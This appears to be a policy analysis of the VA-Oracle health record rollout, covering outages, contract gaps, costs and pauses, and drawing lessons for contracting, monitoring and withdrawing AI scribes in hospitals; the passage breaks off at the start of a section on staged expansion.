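VA OIG's September 2024 audit looked at outages, slowdowns and functions that stopped working. The auditors first counted 360 incidents of at least 30 minutes between Spokane's go-live and the end of August 2022, and studied 35 of them closely. A wider count, up to March 2024 and including incidents as short as a minute, found 826. Those 826 incidents lasted a total of 1,909 hours and 26 minutes, about 6 percent of the whole period if none overlapped.

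| What went wrong | Incidents | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A function did not work | 720 | 1,624 |
| The system was slow | 69 | 135 |
| Both | 10 | 57 |
| An outage, alone or with other problems | 27 | 93 |

Incidents involving a full outage took up about 0.3 percent of the period. For most of the 1,909 hours, only part of the system had failed, sometimes at a single hospital.

The auditors blamed weak control of system changes for 18 of the 35 incidents they studied. On 14 March 2022, an update containing a stray special character corrupted the login credentials of 872 users in Spokane, who lost access to part of the system for ten hours. VA program staff told the auditors that test data need to match the data in the live system. Five more incidents came from gaps in monitoring. In one, a security certificate expired because nobody had added it to the tool that tracks renewals, and three sites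 lost access to some applications for five hours.

These two weaknesses accounted for 77 percent of the hours in the sample. The auditors didn't project that share to all incidents because the sample was small and they had deliberately included the longest incident, which alone made up a quarter of the hours.

### The change that stopped Spokane

That incident began on 3 March 2022, when staff in Spokane found other patients' notes and lab results in the charts they opened. A system change had caused the mix-up. Cerner gave the first ticket a low priority, and three more tickets about wrong names and personal details arrived the same day. The hospital's director then told staff to stop using the system and to consider all electronic patient data corrupted or inaccurate. The disruption lasted 27 hours and 7 minutes, and many veterans had to reschedule their appointments.

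According to VA's ticket records, Cerner took 21 hours and 29 minutes to raise the ticket's priority. According to Cerner's, it took about 40 minutes. Cerner representatives said nobody escalated the incident until the next morning because the ticket had not come in as high priority, which fits VA's records better. Still, a discrepancy this large makes a deadline hard to enforce.

Assigning a low priority was also a mistake that a contract can prevent. One wrong chart looks like one user's problem to a service desk. An agency could list in the contract the events that always count as critical, however many users they affect, starting with charts that contain another patient's data and orders that disappear.

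### What the 2018 contract left out

VA had adopted the Pentagon's functional requirements as its own starting point. Those describe what the software should do, and VA needed separate terms for what the supplier must do when the software fails. The auditors traced many of the problems they found to the lack of such terms:

- **Definitions.** The contract did not define a major incident until May 2020, two years after signing.
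- **Notice.** Cerner had to act "immediately", with no time limit. In the sample, its notifications took from five minutes to two hours and 20 minutes.
- **Measures.** The only incident measure was 99.9 percent uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. The ten hours in which 872 people were locked out of part of the system were not an outage, so they didn't count.
- **Reports.** Cerner had to analyze the root cause of each major incident, but VA program officials said the contract did not explicitly require it to give VA the results. In the sample, 20 of the company's 28 incident reports were incomplete.
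- **Data.** VA could see selected figures on the supplier's dashboard but not all the data behind them. It relied on the company's own reports to work out the credits, or discounts, that the company owed for poor performance.

Better contract terms would not have solved everything, because VA was slow to use the ones it had. The system missed its uptime target in five of roughly its first 18 months. VA took a credit each time but sent no formal letter of concern until April 2022. VA also had problems handling its own incidents. One took almost nine days to resolve, and the response plan that was supposed to cover both sides had a disclaimer on its cover that those running the system did not have to follow it.

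VA had not linked safety reports to these 826 incidents, so nobody knows how much care they delayed. A log of the exact times, sites and functions affected would let safety staff search for late orders and missed doses during those hours, without waiting for someone to mention an outage in a report.

### The recommendations still open

VA agreed to all nine of the auditors' recommendations. VA OIG's tracking page showed this status at the end of March 2026, less than two weeks before the Michigan hospitals went live:

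| Recommendation | VA's target, or date it reported completion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit by contract to real-time data sharing | December 2024 | Open |
| 2. Verify performance figures and the credits owed | December 2024 | Open |
| 3. Rank incidents consistently | December 2024 | Closed January 2026 |
| 4. Set and enforce response times for VA and Oracle | December 2024 | Open |
| 5. Require complete incident reports from the contractor | May 2025 | Open |
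| 6. Teach clinicians the downtime procedures | July 2024 | Closed August 2025 |
| 7. Choose a backup system and train staff on it | July 2024 | Closed August 2025 |
| 8. Review the safety reports found in the audit | January 2025 | Closed November 2025 |
| 9. Link incidents to harm | July 2024 | Closed March 2026 |

VHA had finished all four of its recommendations, while the EHRM Integration Office, which manages the Oracle contract, had finished one of its five. The four still open were 10 to 15 months past VA's own targets, and all concern what Oracle reports or how VA checks it. An agency can train its own staff whenever it chooses, but it usually has to negotiate again to get new data from a supplier after signing a contract.

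### What Cerner disclosed about the unknown queue

A supplier also knows about faults that its other customers have found. Some of Cerner's customers discussed the unknown queue on their user forum four years before VA signed its contract. VA's inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA a warning it could act on. Oracle said that a VA leader had approved the queue.

Both could be true. Someone can approve a failsafe for undeliverable orders without learning that clinicians will get no alert and that staff must check the list every day. A useful disclosure would have covered what triggers the fault, what the user sees, who has to act and what happens if nobody does. An agency should require this information for every known problem that could affect care, and have a named official sign to confirm receiving it. It should also ask for access to the supplier's customer forum before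 signing the contract, since old complaints there might have exposed the queue before it lost any veteran's order.

### Whether the 2023 penalties worked

VA renegotiated its contract with Oracle in May 2023, a month after it halted expansion. It replaced a five-year option to extend the contract with five one-year options, so that it could review progress and renegotiate each year. The uptime target rose to 99.95 percent, which halved the permitted outage time to about 22 minutes a month. VA also added a target for time free of other incidents, and for the first time Oracle would owe credits for resolving tickets late.

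Outages became less of a problem. Verma (2025), who runs Oracle's health business, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that the company had missed the stricter target in four of 29 months, and in none since April 2025. It had missed an easier target in five of the first 18 months.

The record on other incidents is weaker. VA OIG's counts average roughly 17 major incidents a month up to April 2022, 25 a month between then and the new contract terms, and 18 a month between the new terms and March 2024. VA had stopped adding hospitals for nearly all of the last period, which probably helped. Its chief information officer told Congress that continuing to add them would have raised the risk of incidents. The auditors did not evaluate the new terms, partly because some had only just taken effect.

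The target for incident-free time was also generous. VA set it at above 95 percent, which allows just under 36 hours of partial failures in a 30-day month. If incidents didn't overlap, the system had averaged about 94 percent since Spokane's go-live, so Oracle needed only a small improvement to meet the target. Penalties may have helped reduce outages, but the evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of the pause and Oracle's other repairs. The recommendation on verifying credits remains open, so VA can't be sure it collected everything it was owed.

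### From $10 billion to $27 billion

In August 2026 VA raised the contract's ceiling, the most it can order from Oracle, from about $10 billion to $27 billion. Contracting documents quoted in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) attribute the increase to "unanticipated complexities" and extensive customization for individual sites. VA expected to reach the old ceiling by the end of the year. Healthcare Dive reported that 17 of 170 medical centers were on the new system at the time of the increase.

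In 2022 Mike Sicilia, now Oracle's chief executive, told the Senate committee that the company would absorb the cost of "performance or workflow" problems above the original ceiling. The reasons VA gave in 2026 for raising the ceiling sound close to the costs he described. However, Sicilia told lawmakers in November that a wider scope made the increase necessary (Hughes, 2026, *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*). He has a point, since the new ceiling covers a faster schedule, and VA has added Oracle's AI agent and left long-term maintenance with the company. VA has not published how much of the $17 billion pays for new work and how much for old problems. VA can do little to enforce a promise made in testimony unless it is also in the contract.

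Congress also struggled to get answers. Oracle accepted an invitation to a House hearing on 2 September, then declined it (Office of Rep. Maxine Dexter, 2026). The committee's chairman had already written to Sicilia that a written statement or a private roundtable could not replace a public hearing (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2026). Members voted 19–0 to subpoena him and Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman. Sicilia testified in November and denied that Oracle's leaders had influenced the negotiations (Oliverio, 2026). Ellison is due to testify in December.

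VA was in a stronger bargaining position in 2023, when Oracle agreed to tougher terms. It had five hospitals on the system, had stopped expanding and had an option to exercise. By August 2026 it had a public schedule to keep, more hospitals depending on the software and only months of room left under the ceiling. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican on the House committee, said VA would "sever" the contract if it were up to him, but VA would then have needed another record system for all those hospitals. The annual options give VA less bargaining power when it can't credibly threaten to leave.

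This doesn't prove that VA overpaid. VA has not explained how the negotiations reached $27 billion, and it doesn't have to spend up to that ceiling. VA told FedScoop that lawmakers already knew the estimated total price. Still, the options agreed in 2023 run out in May 2028, more than three years before the last planned go-live. Unless VA has extended them, it will have to negotiate again when even more hospitals are on the system.

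### Why the cost estimates differ

Some of the published figures cover only Oracle's contract, and others cover the whole program, including VA's own staff, networks and building work.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Contract, 2018 | Original ceiling for Cerner's work |
| $16 billion | VA's original estimate | Implementation, project management and some infrastructure |
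| $27 billion | Contract, August 2026 | New ceiling for Oracle's work |
| $48 billion | VA, September 2026 | $37 billion for deployment through 2031 and $11 billion to keep the system running |
| $49.8 billion | Institute for Defense Analyses, 2022 | Implementation over 13 years ($32.7 billion) and operation over 15 years ($17.1 billion) |
| $56.5 billion | VA, November 2026 | Total program cost |

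VA's $48 billion estimate is close to the Institute's $49.8 billion only because their differences mostly cancel out. VA estimated $4.3 billion more for deployment but $6.1 billion less for running the system, perhaps because its operating figure covers fewer years. The Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the government, made its estimate before the pause.

The $56.5 billion figure is harder to assess. It is $8.5 billion above the total that VA's deputy secretary gave two months earlier, and auditors were still waiting for the records behind it, according to *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO had been asking for longer than that. At the December 2025 hearing, Harris said VA had given Congress an updated estimate but had not shared it with GAO, MeriTalk reported in *Lawmakers Question VA's EHRM Program Cost Estimate as April Restart Nears*. For now, about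 $50 billion to $57 billion is a reasonable range for the whole program, and Oracle's contract ceiling is roughly half of that.

GAO reports that by March 2025 VA had committed $13.84 billion, including $5.85 billion for the Oracle contract. The Oracle share was more than half of the contract's original $10 billion ceiling, and six hospitals were using the system. Some of that money paid for one-time work that later sites can reuse, but the amount was an early sign that $10 billion would not cover all 170 hospitals. An agency should compare the share of the money it has used with the share of sites it has finished, and renegotiate the price while it can still stop the project.

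### Terms to secure in an AI contract

Buying an AI tool brings all the problems of buying a record system, and the vendor can also change how the tool behaves by replacing its underlying model. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Term | What to write down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, new built-in instructions or a new data source; 24 hours' notice after an urgent security fix | Approval covers only the version that staff tested |
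| Fixed versions | The approved version stays available for 12 months | The vendor's release schedule shouldn't decide when patients meet an untested model |
| Right to retest | A test copy of each new version, and the right to refuse it | Staff need to find errors before clinicians see the drafts |
| Access to logs | Inputs, outputs, versions and times, copied to the agency as they occur | VA and Cerner recorded the same event 21 hours apart |
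| Known faults | A written list at signing, updated monthly, including other customers' reports | Customers had discussed the unknown queue since 2014 |
| Incident deadlines | Notice within an hour, affected patients within five working days, root cause within 30 days | "Immediately" could not be enforced, and Columbus waited 57 days for its list of patients |
| Exit | Data back in a usable format, a fixed price for a handover period and no penalty for stopping | VA needed more from Oracle when it had least room to refuse |

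An AI scribe can run without outages and still leave allergies out of its notes, so the contract also needs a measure of accuracy, such as the share of drafts that need correction. The agency's reviewers should measure this, because otherwise the agency will again depend on the vendor's figures to decide what the vendor owes.

The logs will contain patients' conversations, so the agency should store them under the same protections as the medical record and set a date for deleting them. Privacy is a good reason to limit who can read the logs, but the agency should still keep its own copy rather than rely on the vendor's.

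VA has some of the bargaining power with its scribe vendors that it lacks with Oracle, because its department-wide scribe contract includes more than one company. That helps only if a hospital can switch, so VA should move one clinic from one scribe to another and record what breaks. VA needs to be more careful with Oracle's AI agent. It should have a separate price for the agent and the right to drop it without affecting the record system, so that a hospital can replace its note-writing tool without reopening a $27 billion contract.

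### When the tool changes under its users

Copilot Chat gained web search after VA's inspectors had reviewed it. Web search may well improve answers to general questions, but in a chart summary the tool could mix something from a website with the patient's own history. VA would also want to know whether details from a pasted chart can end up in a search query. VA had not evaluated clinicians' prompts before the change, so it has no earlier results to compare with.

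An agency could handle a change like this in five steps:

1. The vendor describes the change in writing and provides a test copy.
2. Staff run their fixed set of old cases through both versions.
3. Reviewers check 500 new drafts against the recordings or charts, as in a week of routine monitoring.
4. The accountable official accepts the change, refuses it or limits it to certain tasks.
5. A few clinics use the new version first, with extra reviews, before the rest follow.

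The third step takes two reviewers about a week, so 30 days' notice leaves the vendor time to fix a problem. A change to a button's color can skip most of the steps, but a new model or data source should go through all of them. The agency also has to monitor updates to other software the tool depends on. In August 2022, an update to the Edge browser stopped staff in Spokane from opening a dental application, although VA program staff said the problem was already known.

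A new model version needs testing even if it is better on average, because it can still be worse at one hospital or for one kind of patient. Vendors can fairly object that fixed versions are expensive to maintain and keep customers on older models when newer ones make fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to retest quickly, and an agency can accept a better version early.

Even a customer as large as VA may be unable to get Microsoft to freeze a version of a product it sells to everyone. In that case, VA should keep new features switched off until staff have tested them, if the settings allow it. Otherwise, clinicians should write notes and summarize charts in a tool whose changes VA controls. VA GPT may be the better choice, because VA runs it and should be able to decide when its model changes.

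## Pausing, rolling back and restarting

Refusing an update protects patients only if staff find the fault before clinicians start using the new version. After that, an agency can pause or roll back. A pause stops expansion to new sites while existing sites keep using the system. A rollback returns a live site or function to the previous version or to the manual process. VA paused the rollout of its record system four times between 2021 and 2023, but the pauses alone did nothing for veterans at hospitals already using it.

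In September 2022, two months after VA had stopped adding hospitals to its new record system, a private hospital in Columbus ordered antibiotics through VA for Raymond Sands, a 77-year-old veteran with lung cancer. Donovan Smith and Butler describe what followed in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*. A VA pharmacy employee, relying on the new system, told Sands's wife that the drugs were in the mail and gave her a tracking number. The number was for another veteran's package, on its way to Washington State, and Sands's prescription was waiting at a nearby VA pharmacy. He got his antibiotics 36 hours late and died eight days later. Nobody can say whether earlier treatment would have saved him, but VA classified the delay as catastrophic. Staff had already sent Cerner several tickets about wrong tracking numbers.

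### What led to each pause

| Pause | What VA put off | Reason VA gave | Who decided | Planned restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Columbus, then all new sites | Problems in Spokane | Secretary Denis McDonough | After a review of up to 12 weeks |
| June and July 2022 | Seattle and nearby sites, Portland, then Boise | System too unstable and slow | Program office, VHA leaders and Boise's director | January 2023 |
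| October 2022 | All new sites | Slowness, and faults in scheduling, referrals and medication | VA leaders, including Deputy Secretary Donald Remy | June 2023 |
| April 2023 | All new sites except North Chicago | Complaints from veterans and clinicians | McDonough's department, as a "reset" | No date |

The 2021 pause started with Columbus, which VA postponed in mid-March, The Spokesman-Review reported. McDonough, who had taken office the month before, ordered a review of the whole program. In *Statement of the Honorable Denis McDonough* (2021), he told the Senate that VA's staff had no shared definition of a patient safety issue, that training had not worked, and that testers had not rehearsed clinical work under realistic conditions. He promised a test environment where staff could practice before the next go-live. VA resumed the rollout in March 2022 but was postponing sites again within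 three months.

Accounts of that second pause differ. Nextgov's *VA Electronic Record System ‘Not Yet Stable Enough’ for Planned Rollouts* (2022) quotes a note in which VA told employees that the system was not ready for large sites and needed to meet its 99.9 percent uptime target consistently. The Spokesman-Review's *VA delays computer system’s launch in Boise as Senate hearing spotlights harm* attributes the delay to the newspaper obtaining a draft of the OIG's report on the unknown queue. VA may have delayed the launches for both reasons. If the leak prompted the delay, VA's leaders were reacting to a problem that their own staff had ranked among the most serious a year earlier.

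VA called off Boise's switch to the new health record three days before it was due. McDonough said the project team had decided, in consultation with VHA. Federal News Network (2022) reported that Terry Adirim, who ran the program office, told senators the same day that the decision came from the hospital's director and VHA's leaders. The accounts are compatible, and the decision was probably right, but it is unclear from them whether any one of these people could have stopped the switch alone.

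VA then took a closer look at the sites already using the system and found more faults, which led to the October delay, according to VA (2022). In April 2023 it stopped setting dates and instead set conditions for resuming. VA (2023) listed these as clear improvements in clinicians' and veterans' experience, sustained reliability, better productivity "and more". Neil Evans, then the program's acting director, said VA had "tried to fix this plane while flying it".

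Conditions for restarting are better than dates, because VA had missed both restart dates it set in 2022. But these conditions included no numerical targets, so VA could later decide for itself how much improvement was enough. The pause also lasted longer than is usually reported. In the 46 months between White City's go-live in June 2022 and Michigan's in April 2026, North Chicago was the only hospital to switch to the new record.

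### Why no hospital went back to VistA

All six original sites were still using the Federal EHR in late 2025, and VA's count of 19 live sites in 2026 includes them. In October 2022 a reporter asked Shereef Elnahal, who then ran VHA, whether the live sites could go back to VistA until VA had fixed the new system. He said that would bring "more risk than benefit", according to The Spokesman-Review's *VA postpones rollout of computer system tested in Spokane until mid-2023* (2022).

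VA has not published an analysis behind that answer, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. Spokane's staff had been writing notes, orders and prescriptions in the new record for two years. VA would have had to copy all of these into VistA and translate them into VistA's codes, and wrong drug codes had reached other hospitals through a transfer between the two systems. Staff would also have had to re-enter every outstanding order by hand, as they did at go-live, and would have missed any order they did not know was lost.

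Some staff had joined since the switch and had never used VistA, and the rest had reorganized their work around the new software. Adirim told senators that a hospital can take up to six months to return to normal after changing record systems. Going back to VistA would have caused a second such disruption, and a third when the hospital switched to the new system again.

Going back is therefore much easier in the first days than after a year. An agency could keep the old system up to date for a fixed period, such as two weeks, and schedule a decision for the last day on whether to keep the new one. Cerner's help desk found Spokane's 2,000 lost orders five days after go-live, well within such a period. Keeping both systems current is tedious and risks errors, so the period has to be short and the agency needs extra staff to do the copying.

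VA had no way to roll back the system, which left it in an awkward position. In July 2022 reporters asked McDonough why a system too unreliable for Seattle or Boise was safe enough for Spokane, and he gave no clear answer. A defensible answer is that starting the system at a new hospital carries different risks from withdrawing it from one that already uses it, but this holds only if VA makes the existing sites safer in the meantime. Gerard Cox, VHA's senior patient safety official, told senators that the system was working only because staff were "double-checking, triple-checking things". He still thought VA had added enough safeguards to keep using it.

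### The letters to 41,500 veterans

In October 2022, VA began writing to about 41,500 veterans whose care the system might have delayed. VA's patient safety experts had identified them using Oracle's data on all patients enrolled at the sites with the new system. Elnahal said VA had evidence that each veteran had been affected by "commands not getting where they need to go".

The letter asked veterans to check that their prescriptions were correct, their appointments were scheduled and their test results had arrived. Anyone who thought their care had suffered could phone a dedicated call center, and a care team would follow up within five business days. The call center was a good idea because it kept thousands of calls away from clinics that were already seeing fewer patients.

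In its letter, VA asked patients to look for failures that are hard for them to see. A veteran can notice a missing pill bottle but may not know that a doctor ordered a follow-up visit. VA had enough information to list the people affected, so staff could have checked their orders first and then written to patients about any that were outstanding. A message such as "Your doctor ordered a heart test on 4 December and we can't find a result" is more useful than a request to check everything. VA also apologized for "any inconvenience or concern", which is mild wording for someone whose cancer referral might have gone missing.

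VA sent the letters two years after orders first went missing in Spokane. Donovan Smith and Butler write that VA notified more than 70,000 veterans in late 2022. They don't explain why their count differs, though VA may have sent more letters after the first batch.

An agency that withdraws an AI tool will face the same job. If an AI scribe left out allergies, the agency should write to patients, asking them to check their allergy list and report anything missing. It should write first to patients whose recordings mention an allergy that isn't in their chart.

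### Working while the system is down

Even without a rollback, hospitals need a way to work during an outage. Downtime procedures cover how staff find a patient's history, write orders and give drugs while the record is unavailable, and how they enter the paperwork afterward. VA OIG's 2024 audit found weaknesses in both the procedures and the preparation for outages, and VHA did not satisfy the auditors on either until August 2025, almost five years after the record went live in Spokane.

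Spokane had needed those procedures in March 2022, when its staff stopped using the record for a day and then went back to the same system. That is the closest VA came to a rollback.

The technical backup failed at times too. Kurt DelBene, VA's chief information officer, told senators in 2022 that when one part of the system broke, the part meant to take over sometimes didn't. Staff can't rely on a backup that nobody has tried under real conditions.

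Some clinicians made their own workarounds. A nurse in Spokane kept a spreadsheet of upcoming appointments because reminders disappeared from the record, and a primary care doctor who didn't trust the system to record the dose wrote prescriptions on paper. These habits probably protected patients, but they also put information where the next clinician couldn't find it, and they end when the person who invented them leaves.

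### Three ways to withdraw an AI tool

An AI scribe is easier to withdraw than a hospital record, and an agency can do it in steps of increasing size.

The smallest step is to switch off one function. If a scribe makes mistakes in its medication lists but writes the rest of the note well, the hospital can turn off the lists and have doctors enter the drugs themselves. VA has done something similar with ordinary software. In September 2025, eight weeks after someone first reported the problem, it told doctors and pharmacists not to use a dose-checking tool because they could not tell which of its content was correct. A VA spokesman said that none of the incidents the reporters raised, including this one, had affected patient care. But VA stopped the tool by email, which is less safe than removing the button because it depends on busy people reading the message. One clinician in Spokane complained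 of "alert fatigue" from so many messages.

If the fault came with an update, the agency can restore the earlier model version. To do this, it needs a contract that keeps the old version available and a copy of the prompts and templates used with it, since a prompt written for the new model may work badly with the old one. Staff should test the restored version on their fixed set of old cases before clinicians use it. They should also check why the vendor replaced it, because the update may have corrected a different fault.

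The last step is for doctors to go back to typing their notes. This is simple for one doctor on one afternoon, but harder for a hospital that relies on the time saved. Suppose a scribe saves each clinician the 10 hours a month that VA estimated for its VA GPT pilot, or half an hour per working day, and the hospital has filled that half hour with one more patient. If 50 clinicians lose the scribe, the hospital has to cancel about 50 appointments or ask for 25 hours of overtime each day. Managers should decide beforehand which appointments they would cancel, and should avoid booking all the saved time until the tool has a long record of working well.

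Staff should take the smallest step that is sure to cover the fault. If they can't identify the cause by a set time, they should take the next larger step and investigate afterward. For chat tools, returning to manual work also means blocking clinical use of the tool, since a notice alone may push some clinicians to chatbots on their own phones.

### What stopping cannot undo

Turning off a scribe doesn't remove its text from the charts. At 50,000 notes a month, the scribes would add about 1,700 notes a day, so taking two weeks to decide what to do about a faulty version would leave staff about 23,000 more notes to search. By then other clinicians will have copied passages into later notes, and outside hospitals will have received some of the originals. Staff can correct the original notes, but they can't undo treatment that a doctor has already given based on them.

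Clinicians may also be worse at the work when they return to doing it without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, whether doctors used the AI depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

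Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The share without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. One explanation is that doctors who get used to an AI marking polyps search less actively when it is off.

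The study was observational, so it can't rule out other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer growths. The third row of the table adds to the doubt because it shows that doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it arrived. That is odd if lost skill was the only change, since the AI should have made up for at least some of it. Differences in the patients, the workload or the doctors' attention may have affected both groups.

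The study is a good reason to measure clinicians' skill, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose, and detecting polyps is a different skill from writing notes. A hospital can measure its own clinicians by having each work without the scribe one day a month, which gives up only about a twentieth of the time the scribe saves. Reviewers could then score those notes against the ones from before the scribe arrived. The day would also serve as a downtime drill. It matters most for newly trained doctors, who may never have written notes without AI.

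### Stop rules for an AI scribe

A stop rule states, before launch, which result will make the agency withdraw a tool or stop expanding its use. Under OMB's memorandum, agencies must already stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the required practices, but they decide what counts as failure in use. Without a written rule, the people who chose the tool will make that decision, and they will make it under time pressure.

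The rules below are illustrative. They assume that reviewers check 500 drafts and 500 signed notes a week and mix in ten notes with planted errors.

| Measure | Threshold | Who may stop it | Fallback | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the wrong patient's chart | One case | Patient safety manager on duty | Typed notes across the hospital | One hour |
| Patient harmed by an error the clinician could not have spotted | One case | Hospital's chief of staff | Switch off the function; if the cause is unclear, typed notes | Same day |
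| Drafts needing correction | 34 or more of 500, two weeks running | Head of monitoring | Earlier version | Two working days |
| Serious errors in signed notes | Six or more in four weeks | Head of monitoring | Earlier version; typed notes if errors continue | One working day |
| Model version that staff have not approved | Any use | Head of clinical IT | Approved version, or typed notes | Same day |
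| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Fewer than 30 of 40 in a month | Accountable official | No new sites until reviewers improve | One week |

The fourth threshold is high enough that chance alone should rarely trigger it. If one signed note in 1,000 has a serious error, reviewers should find about two among the 2,000 they read in four weeks. They would find six or more in about one in 60 four-week periods, or roughly once every four and a half years. If the true rate tripled, they would find six or more in just over half of four-week periods. A lower threshold would catch a bad version sooner but lead to good ones being withdrawn more often, and after a few false alarms managers would start ignoring the rule.

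The last row calls for a pause because the hospital can't tell whether the scribe has become worse when its reviewers are tired. That is a reason not to give the tool to anyone else, but it isn't evidence that the scribe has declined.

Each person in the third column should be able to act without asking permission or having to justify a good-faith stop that later proves unnecessary. Restarting should require signatures from both the accountable official and someone in patient safety. Stops should also have a time limit. After 14 days, for example, the official would have to restart the tool, withdraw it for good, or extend the stop and publish the reason. Otherwise a tool can stay stopped for months with nobody working on it. Before launch, the hospital should rehearse the one-hour stop on an ordinary weekday and time it.

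### The case against stopping

Withdrawing an AI scribe can also harm patients, because doctors make mistakes in the notes they type. Suppose doctors write 50,000 notes a month, and 0.15 percent of typed notes, or 75, contain a serious error. With the scribe, the number is normally 50, but it rises to 60 after an update. Withdrawing the scribe would then add 15 serious errors a month. If the update had raised the number to 100, withdrawing the scribe would prevent 25. The sensible threshold for withdrawal is therefore near the error rate for typed notes, which an agency knows only if it measured that rate before launch.

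Delaying the whole program also has drawbacks. The wrong drug codes endangered veterans because VA was running two record systems at once, and every year of delay keeps both in use longer. Elnahal, who learned medicine on VistA, called it "too old" to meet veterans' future needs. VA's spokesman, Pete Kasperowicz, blamed the previous administration for leaving the program "nearly dormant for almost two years". VA expected the 2023 reset to cut that year's costs by $400 million, but it later had to pay for the postponed work.

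These are good arguments against stopping for small or uncertain losses and against pauses with no work plan. They are weaker when nobody knows how large a fault is. The harm from typed notes is familiar and fairly steady, whereas one draft in the wrong chart could be the only one or the first of thousands. Stopping for a day or two costs some overtime and lets staff find out which. The 2022 pause also limited the damage from the drug codes, a problem VA had not yet discovered, because each added hospital would have sent more prescriptions through the faulty code.

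### What VA fixed before restarting

In December 2025, four months before the Michigan go-lives, Oracle described changes at the six live sites in *Statement of the Honorable Seema Verma* (Verma, 2025). The software now merges records from VistA and outside hospitals and removes duplicates. It shows 75 percent fewer duplicate warnings about antidepressants. Primary care doctors in Columbus spent 29 minutes per patient in the record in November 2025, down from 66 in their first month. By September, every site but Roseburg was above its old level of productivity.

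Oracle and VA also expanded the practice sessions they had piloted at North Chicago, in which staff from different jobs work through about 100 realistic scenarios together. McDonough had promised this kind of rehearsal in 2021. In the first two weeks in Michigan, more than 1,300 "super users", the staff who help colleagues learn, took part. Of these, 63 percent said they felt moderately or greatly more capable of using the system. The rest felt only slightly more capable, or no more capable, with four months to go before launch.

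VA officials made broader claims at the April restart, saying they had fixed "hundreds of problems" and removed bureaucracy that was holding the project back (The Hospitalist, 2026).

Of the general conditions VA set in 2023, reliability had clearly improved, productivity had recovered on VA's measure, and clinicians' satisfaction had improved but was still below VA's target. An internal VA study, which Donovan Smith and Butler obtained, found in September 2024 that the system had a "large negative impact" on care. Primary care visits at the live sites had fallen by 30 to 40 percent and had not recovered. This finding and Verma's figures can both be accurate, because the finding is a year older and VA's productivity formula takes account of providers' work and expenses, but the number of visits still affects veterans waiting for appointments.

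Two VA officials told the same reporters that the Michigan hospitals would get essentially the same system as Spokane, but Evans called it "entirely different". In February 2025 David Case, then the acting inspector general, said VA had fixed some flaws but that problems with schedule changes, missed appointments and pharmacy software persisted.

### The North Chicago exception

VA exempted North Chicago from the 2023 halt because it shares that hospital with the Department of Defense, which was near the end of its own rollout of the same product. VA wanted one record system to cover everyone treated there, including Navy recruits. The hospital switched in March 2024.

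The exception gave VA a trial of its improvements at a single site. Between the switch and August 2025, VA logged 48 safety events there in which the record system played a role, or just under three a month. Of these, 34 were minor, 13 moderate and one major. VA presents the site as a success, but three administrators who watched the switch said that VA had needed extra staff to make the pharmacy and clinical trials work, and doubted that it could do the same for several hospitals at once. A single site with plenty of help can show that the software is usable, but not how it will do when the same helpers have to cover four hospitals.

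### Thirteen sites in six months

VA took six months to bring its 13 new hospitals live in 2026, compared with more than three years for the first six. There are good reasons to move quickly, since each new site can use the last one's training material and VA gets closer to running a single system. Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence told reporters in 2025 that "the system does now work" and that VA would not proceed at a hospital that wasn't ready. VA planned to hire 400 people in 2026 to support the expansion, about 31 per new site.

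The evidence from those sites is thin so far. In November 2026, VA officials told GAO that hospitals were generally meeting their targets, but they were referring only to the four in Michigan. Nine others had switched later, the last of them only weeks before. EconoTimes noted that GAO had not checked the measures or the data, and VA had not finished its survey of users. According to GAO, users were generally dissatisfied in 2024, so the survey is the obvious way to find out whether the 2026 version is better. Four more hospitals are due to switch in January.

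The pace makes a fault harder to catch in time. All 13 sites went live within about six months, which is as long as one hospital may need to return to normal. Steven Braverman, VHA's chief operating officer until September 2025, said he had warned the program's leaders that moving too quickly could make it harder to find and fix problems at one hospital before starting the next. He also worried that neighboring hospitals switching in the same months could not take each other's patients when care slowed. With 26 go-lives spread over 2027, about 13 hospitals would be in their first six months at any given time.

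Some faults also take much longer than six months to find. If an error like the wrong drug codes had started in Michigan in April 2026, and VA again took 29 months to notice, it would be found in September 2028. By then, at least 45 hospitals would be using the system if VA keeps to its schedule.

Even the basic safety numbers are disputed. By August 2025, VA's patient safety center had counted 4,601 cases of harm in which the system played a role, including 10 catastrophic and 46 major ones. VA had confirmed six deaths in which the system was a potential cause. Kasperowicz said more than 99 percent of the cases involved no actual harm and that staff had been told to flag every possible issue. If he meant the same total, he was counting at most 46 cases as real harm, fewer than the 56 that the center had rated major or catastrophic. Many of the minor cases may have been trivial, but VA would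 have to explain which of the serious ones it no longer counts as harm.

In November 2026 the association that represents VA's physicians and dentists asked for another pause (Graham, 2026). It wants independent safety reviews, and repairs at the hospitals already using the system, before VA adds more hospitals. On the published evidence, the Michigan results don't justify either stopping the program or doubling its yearly pace. Briefly delaying January's wave until VA has the survey results would cost much less than another multi-year halt.

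### Expanding AI in stages

An agency can spread a scribe from two hospitals to eight, then 30, then the rest, and learn something at each stage that it can use in the next. VA's record suggests several rules:

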